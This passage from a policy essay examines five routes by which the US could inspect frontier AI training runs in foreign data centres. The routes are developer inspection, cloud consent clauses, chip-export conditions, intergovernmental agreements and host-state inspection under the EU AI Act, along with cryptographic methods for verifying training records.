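No route avoids Chinese law without Beijing's agreement, because Article 36 covers any record of information, however harmless. The five routes are therefore mainly useful in Europe and in countries that buy American chips.

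### Inspecting the developer

Congress could put the duty on the developer, as most of the current bills do. The developer would declare the cluster, the dates, the number of chips and the planned size of the model. An inspector in the developer's office would then read the code and logs through an engineer's login, pick a saved copy of the weights and have the developer run safety tests on it. Finally, the inspector would compare the logs with the cloud provider's invoices.

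That comparison could expose a hidden run. Suppose the San Francisco developer with machines in Sweden shows logs for a trillion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Microsoft's invoices show 20,000 H100s for 150 days, which would deliver about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. The difference of 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations is about two months' work for the whole cluster. The developer may have trained a second model, or it may have run the chips at only 23% utilisation. To tell which, the inspector would need Microsoft's readings of how busy the chips were.

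The developer can show its own trade secrets to anyone, but the GDPR still protects the people named in its training data. European data-protection authorities treat remote viewing from outside the EU as a transfer if the viewer belongs to a separate organisation. Letting an inspector in San Francisco scroll through web pages stored in Sweden would therefore count as a transfer of personal data. The developer could avoid this by running the inspector's searches in Sweden and showing only the counts, such as how many documents describe a particular pathogen.

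A dishonest developer could still present an early, harmless copy of the weights, or rent more chips under a name the inspector does not know. This route also does not cover developers outside US jurisdiction, like the French company in Brandenburg.

Inspecting developers has the most political support of the five routes. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's law leaves companies to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Anthropic endorsed the California bill in 2025, while industry groups such as the Consumer Technology Association criticised it. Singer and colleagues note that California still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models, so government bodies may not yet be able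 to use their legal power to verify companies' claims effectively.

### Consent before the run starts

A cloud provider could ask customers to consent to inspection when they sign the contract. The consent clause would name the agency, list the records it may receive and specify what triggers a request, such as chip hours above a certain limit. The provider would report the agreed usage measurements itself. The customer would keep the encryption keys to its code and weights, and promise to open the files to an inspector within a fixed number of days of a request.

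Consent resolves the contractual objection and most of the trade-secret objection, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with France's 1968 law, which a company cannot waive. A developer that dislikes a consent clause can also rent from another provider, unless the US government makes such clauses a condition of supplying chips.

#### What US chip deals have required

The Validated End User programme for data centres has the most detailed public terms. BIS wrote in October 2024 that, in addition to on-site reviews, it could require an approved operator to refuse computing power above set limits to companies or countries of concern. Operators would report every six months on their chips, customers and how the computing power was being used. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, in the version in force in June 2026, requires each applicant to sign a statement that it "agrees to allow on-site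 reviews by U.S. Government officials".

BIS also allowed for foreign law to some extent. The 2024 rule asked applicants to list current and potential customers "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances", so an operator whose national law required it to keep those names secret could explain this and still apply. The host government could also object before the chips arrived by withholding its own assurances.

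By June 2026 the text also included a question for some applicants about how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. It suggested measuring the delay of signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, which reveals nothing about the workload. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometres from it.

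Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, buyers in favoured allied countries had to sign a certificate agreeing not to rent out the chips, without BIS's permission, for training export-controlled models for companies based outside those countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the certificate, which the exporter had to send to BIS if the buyer's chips reached a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A Swedish operator would thus have had to know what a Saudi customer was training, although the certificate gave it no new way to find out. Morrison Foerster recalls that industry and US allies protested against the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

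A draft US rule from early 2026 provided for on-site inspections only at very large sites. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that foreign buyers of up to 100,000 chips might need government-to-government assurances, while installations approaching 200,000 chips could face on-site inspections. The 20,000-chip runs considered earlier would have been far below the inspection level. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

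#### How the conditions lapsed in the Emirates

Such terms can disappear quickly, as they did in the United Arab Emirates. In an early round of permits, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only data centres managed by approved American operators could run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also approved shipments to the Emirati state-run company G42, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

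At a meeting the following March, the United States promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment". Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture", which presumably meant a shared view of activity in that environment. The full security terms do not appear to be public.

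On 14 July the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into the same export group as long-standing NATO allies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that G42 could then buy advanced chips free of the earlier security conditions, apparently without making new security commitments in return. The November rule restored a licence requirement for serving large Chinese customers from the Emirates, but not general oversight of what G42 trains.

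Even while they last, chip conditions do not bind the operator's customers. To bind them in Johor, BIS would have to make the building's owner put the same terms into its lease, and the tenant put them into its contract with the developer. Inspectors would also learn little about how dangerous a model is under the published terms, which let officials check security, chip numbers and customers but do not mention testing weights or reading training logs.

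### Agreements between governments

The CLOUD Act lets the United States sign agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's companies. According to Lawfare, the British agreement was signed in 2019 and took effect in 2022, and the Australian one was signed in 2021 and took effect in 2024.

Under the British agreement, police in London obtain an order under British law. A designated British authority checks that the order meets the agreement's terms and sends it to, say, Google in California. Google can raise objections with that authority and then with the US Justice Department. If it does not object, it can hand over the data, because the agreement removes the US legal bar on doing so. US orders to British companies follow the same steps, with the two countries' roles swapped.

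The agreement would be of little use for inspecting a training run:

- Orders must concern serious crime, which the British agreement defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Training a large model is not a crime.
- Each order must identify a particular person, account or device, so officials could not ask for every run above 10²⁶ operations.
- US investigators may not use the agreement to target people or companies in Britain, so a London developer would be out of reach.

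The agreement has mostly helped the British. In its first two years, British authorities sent more than 20,000 requests and the Americans sent 63, according to the Justice Department's report to Congress. American companies hold most of the data, and US law already let American investigators order those companies to produce it.

#### The stalled talks with the EU

On 26 September 2019, the EU and the United States opened formal negotiations (Wahl, 2019, *E-Evidence*), which they limited to electronic evidence in criminal investigations. According to Lawfare, the US Justice Department and Europol, the EU's police agency, agree that the 2010 EU-US legal assistance treaty cannot handle the number of requests promptly. CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* notes that a CLOUD Act agreement would add a faster procedure without replacing that treaty.

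Seven years later there is no agreement. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), an Atlantic Council paper based on two workshops with officials, companies and researchers, says the talks were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 but are now frozen. A joint ministerial meeting planned for late June 2026 disappeared from the public calendar without explanation. Workshop participants blamed the wider political quarrel, especially American demands for control of Greenland, and thought a lack of US interest was a bigger obstacle than European reluctance. Microsoft, which helped pay for the paper and took part in the workshops, is not neutral, though it would also have to deal with the conflicting orders if the talks failed.

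The EU has a reason to bargain. Since 18 August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has allowed European investigators to order data directly from companies that serve customers in the EU, including American ones. US law generally forbids the American companies from giving the contents of communications to foreign governments. Only Washington can lift that ban, and it could ask for cooperation on AI inspections in return.

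A safety agreement would need different terms. It could cover training runs above an agreed size, name a regulator on each side, require reasons for every request and limit what inspectors may take away. It would satisfy the treaty exceptions in Article 32 and the GDPR, so a cloud provider in Sweden would no longer have to choose between US and EU law. But the EU would surely want the same rights over American developers' runs in Virginia, and a US administration that already objects to European regulation of its technology companies would be unlikely to agree. Inspectors would also see only what the agreement listed, and the host state would probably keep a right to refuse on security grounds.

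### Letting the host state inspect

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on large models offered in the EU. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will pass them. The French developer in Brandenburg performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it reaches that threshold on day 15 of its 150-day run. If the developer plans to sell the model, the Commission should hear about the run at least four months before training ends.

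Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the records a developer must already keep of the model's design, where its training data came from, how many operations the training used and how long it took. The Commission can also ask for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

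Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a risk to the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

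The Commission could share its findings with US regulators under Article 78 of the AI Act. That article protects trade secrets and source code, but allows the exchange of confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an adequate confidentiality arrangement. A US regulator could ask the Commission to run a particular test and receive the score, while the weights stayed in Brandenburg. Amazon would not have to disclose anything, and the developer would be obeying European law.

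The United States would have to rely on the European Commission's inspection. It could not choose its own sample or easily check whether the tests were thorough, and the Commission might refuse to look for something that worried only the United States. The Commission's mandate also excludes models that developers keep for internal research, even though some dangers, such as theft of the weights, arise before release.

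Cooperation among national AI safety institutes could improve trust in tests of AI models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and one of Anthropic's Claude models before release. They and several other institutes have since run joint exercises to compare their methods. But the developers gave access voluntarily, and the institutes tested models that were nearly ready for release rather than auditing training runs. Their cooperation also does not give one government a right to another country's results.

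According to DFRLab, the US administration has threatened trade sanctions over European digital rules and presented online safety laws as censorship. The administration might be reluctant to rely on inspectors whose powers come from another European digital law. European officials also have doubts about US regulators. The EU relied on the Federal Trade Commission's independence when it approved transfers of personal data, but a recent Supreme Court ruling lets the president remove the agency's members more easily. European officials might ask for guarantees that a US safety regulator is independent before giving it a developer's secrets.

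### Proving agreed facts without opening the run

An inspector may need answers to only a few questions. Both governments could agree on these questions, such as how many operations the run used, whether the developer trained on certain documents, and how the model scored on a test of biological knowledge. They would review the source code of a small inspection program that calculates the answers. The developer would run it beside the model in a protected machine in the host state, and the chips would attest that they had run exactly that program. Washington would receive a short signed report, and the code, data and weights would stay in the machine.

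Shavit proposed an early version for AI treaties in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of the run. Inspectors would later take fingerprints from a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched the transcript. This was only a design, but researchers have since built several of the pieces.

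#### A prototype that records every update

The most practical prototype so far comes from Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*. Their software follows a run in four steps:

1. It records the starting weights and the declared training procedure.
2. At every update, it saves fingerprints of the weights before and after, together with short codes that identify the training data used.
3. It signs each record and links it to the one before, so that nobody can later change a record without breaking the chain.
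4. It repeats randomly chosen updates and checks that the results match.

The fingerprint is fast to compute because it multiplies each table of weights by a much narrower table of fixed numbers. If a table has 10,000 columns and its fingerprint has 100, Liu and Sharma's proof shows that a change must alter at least 101 weights in every row it touches to leave the fingerprint intact. Changing only a few weights would therefore change the fingerprint.

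Repeating updates makes larger cheats risky. If the software repeats each update with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

At *p* = 1%, a single false update has a 1% chance of being discovered, but the chance of discovering at least one of 300 false updates is 95%. The checks happen on the developer's side, so an inspector does not need a second cluster.

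Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same overhead held for a 150-day run on 20,000 chips, the run would take up to 28 days longer and cost about $27 million more at $2 per chip per hour. Nobody has shown that it would hold for a model 500 times larger.

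The system is also not ready for a hostile setting. It depends on a disguised program on the developer's own machine that signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. In 2004, cryptographers broke an influential early scheme for hiding keys in software, and a frontier developer or a government could put far more effort into an attack. Liu and Sharma built the system to make published research easier to check. In both settings they consider, the verifier has the finished model, which a developer would not want to give a foreign inspector.

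*OVIG* (2026) also repeats random parts of a run, but to check for a customer whether a hired company did the training. The customer publishes the starting model, the dataset and the training procedure, and a committee repeats the chosen parts. The company is paid only if every repeated part passes. A developer could hardly use this for a secret model without first limiting who sees the data.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

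A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system well suited to inspection. The developer first fixes its dataset and weights with a cryptographic commitment, which hides them but prevents later substitution, and proves that the training produced those weights. An auditor can then ask new questions about them, so an inspector would not have to think of every question before the run.

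The calculations are still far too slow for a frontier run. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion, each proof would take about a day, while the update itself takes about a second. More machines would shorten the proving time but add to the cost.

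Developers could prove something narrower than a full training run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to a fixed model. It also describes a proof that a saved model reaches a stated level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for that proof does not depend on how long the training took. An inspector could use it to learn how well a model predicts a set of dangerous texts, but not how the developer trained it or whether a second model exists.

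#### Signed records

Signed records are much cheaper and prove less. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts that a developer can sign and attach to a particular model file, including its datasets, code, chip type, and start and end times. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement was true.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) reduces that problem by having a separate platform run the training and sign the record. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and receives the trained model with a signed list of what went into it. So far the platform handles only fairly simple tasks on tables and images. For a frontier model, the cloud provider would be the natural choice to run the platform, but it would need to see much more of the customer's work than Amazon or Microsoft now wants to see.

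Attestation by the chips could replace trust in the platform, but attacks such as TEE.fail have already forged attestations on machines the attacker could physically access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand attacks by a government "substantial" but narrowing. It also discusses chips that would train only after several parties had signed their approval. Sweden and the United States could each hold a key, but nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what would happen to a run if one government stopped responding.

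Even a perfect proof covers only the machines that produce it and the questions both sides agreed to ask. Inspectors could still combine it with the provider's invoices to learn most of what they need for a routine inspection. Governments would have to trust the inspection program, the chip makers and each other's choice of questions, so technical methods still require some kind of political agreement.

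### Whether reserved access defeats a sovereign cloud

A ministry pays extra for a sovereign cloud because it wants no foreign government to read its files. An exception for safety inspectors seems to defeat that purpose. If Amazon built software that let inspectors read a customer's memory, it could not guarantee that prosecutors and intelligence agencies would never use it too. Every customer would be less safe, including those who had never trained a model.

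That is a strong reason not to inspect through the provider, but a much weaker reason to reject inspection altogether. Amazon gains no ability to read the workload when a developer opens its own files or a protected program reports a test score. On a cloud like S3NS, the French authorities could review the inspection program and decide whether to allow it, so that neither Google nor the US government could install one without their approval.

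Some participants in DFRLab's workshops feared a "kill switch", meaning Washington could use Europe's dependence on American technology to force concessions. Threatening to withhold chips from an operator that refuses an inspector would confirm that fear, even if the inspector never saw a customer's file. Others thought the risk was exaggerated but agreed that sovereignty had become largely a political signal in Brussels. A buyer who wants to send that signal may reject any report to Washington, even a harmless one.

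An inspection law need not affect most of these buyers. A hospital or ministry that uses a finished model would not come near 10²⁶ training operations, and the law could exclude it by counting only chips that could plausibly have taken part in a large run. The law would then cover a few commercial developers, which mostly use ordinary cloud regions.

### When the host state refuses

Inspection by agreement requires the consent of governments that may have good reasons to refuse. Sweden would probably help examine a dangerous model, since its own citizens would be at risk too. China would be much less likely to let Americans examine a leading Chinese model, and the models that worry US officials most may well be Chinese.

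Neither cooperation nor a US order to a cloud provider would get an inspector into Shanghai, and abandoning cooperation would only lose the access available in Sweden and Germany. For uncooperative countries, the United States would have to rely on outside evidence such as chip sales, satellite images and power use, and on controlling the supply of chips.

Pressure can also change a government's mind, as it did when China accepted audit inspections. It works best on countries that need American chips and do not regard the developer as a national asset. Malaysia fits that description when a Chinese company rents machines in Johor.

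The Emirates are a harder case because the state controls G42. If G42 trained a frontier model at home, the government would have to decide whether to let inspectors examine its own company. Chip licences gave Washington a way to insist on access, but it relaxed them in July without securing another. BIS could restore the licence requirement for future shipments, but chips already in the Emirates would keep running.
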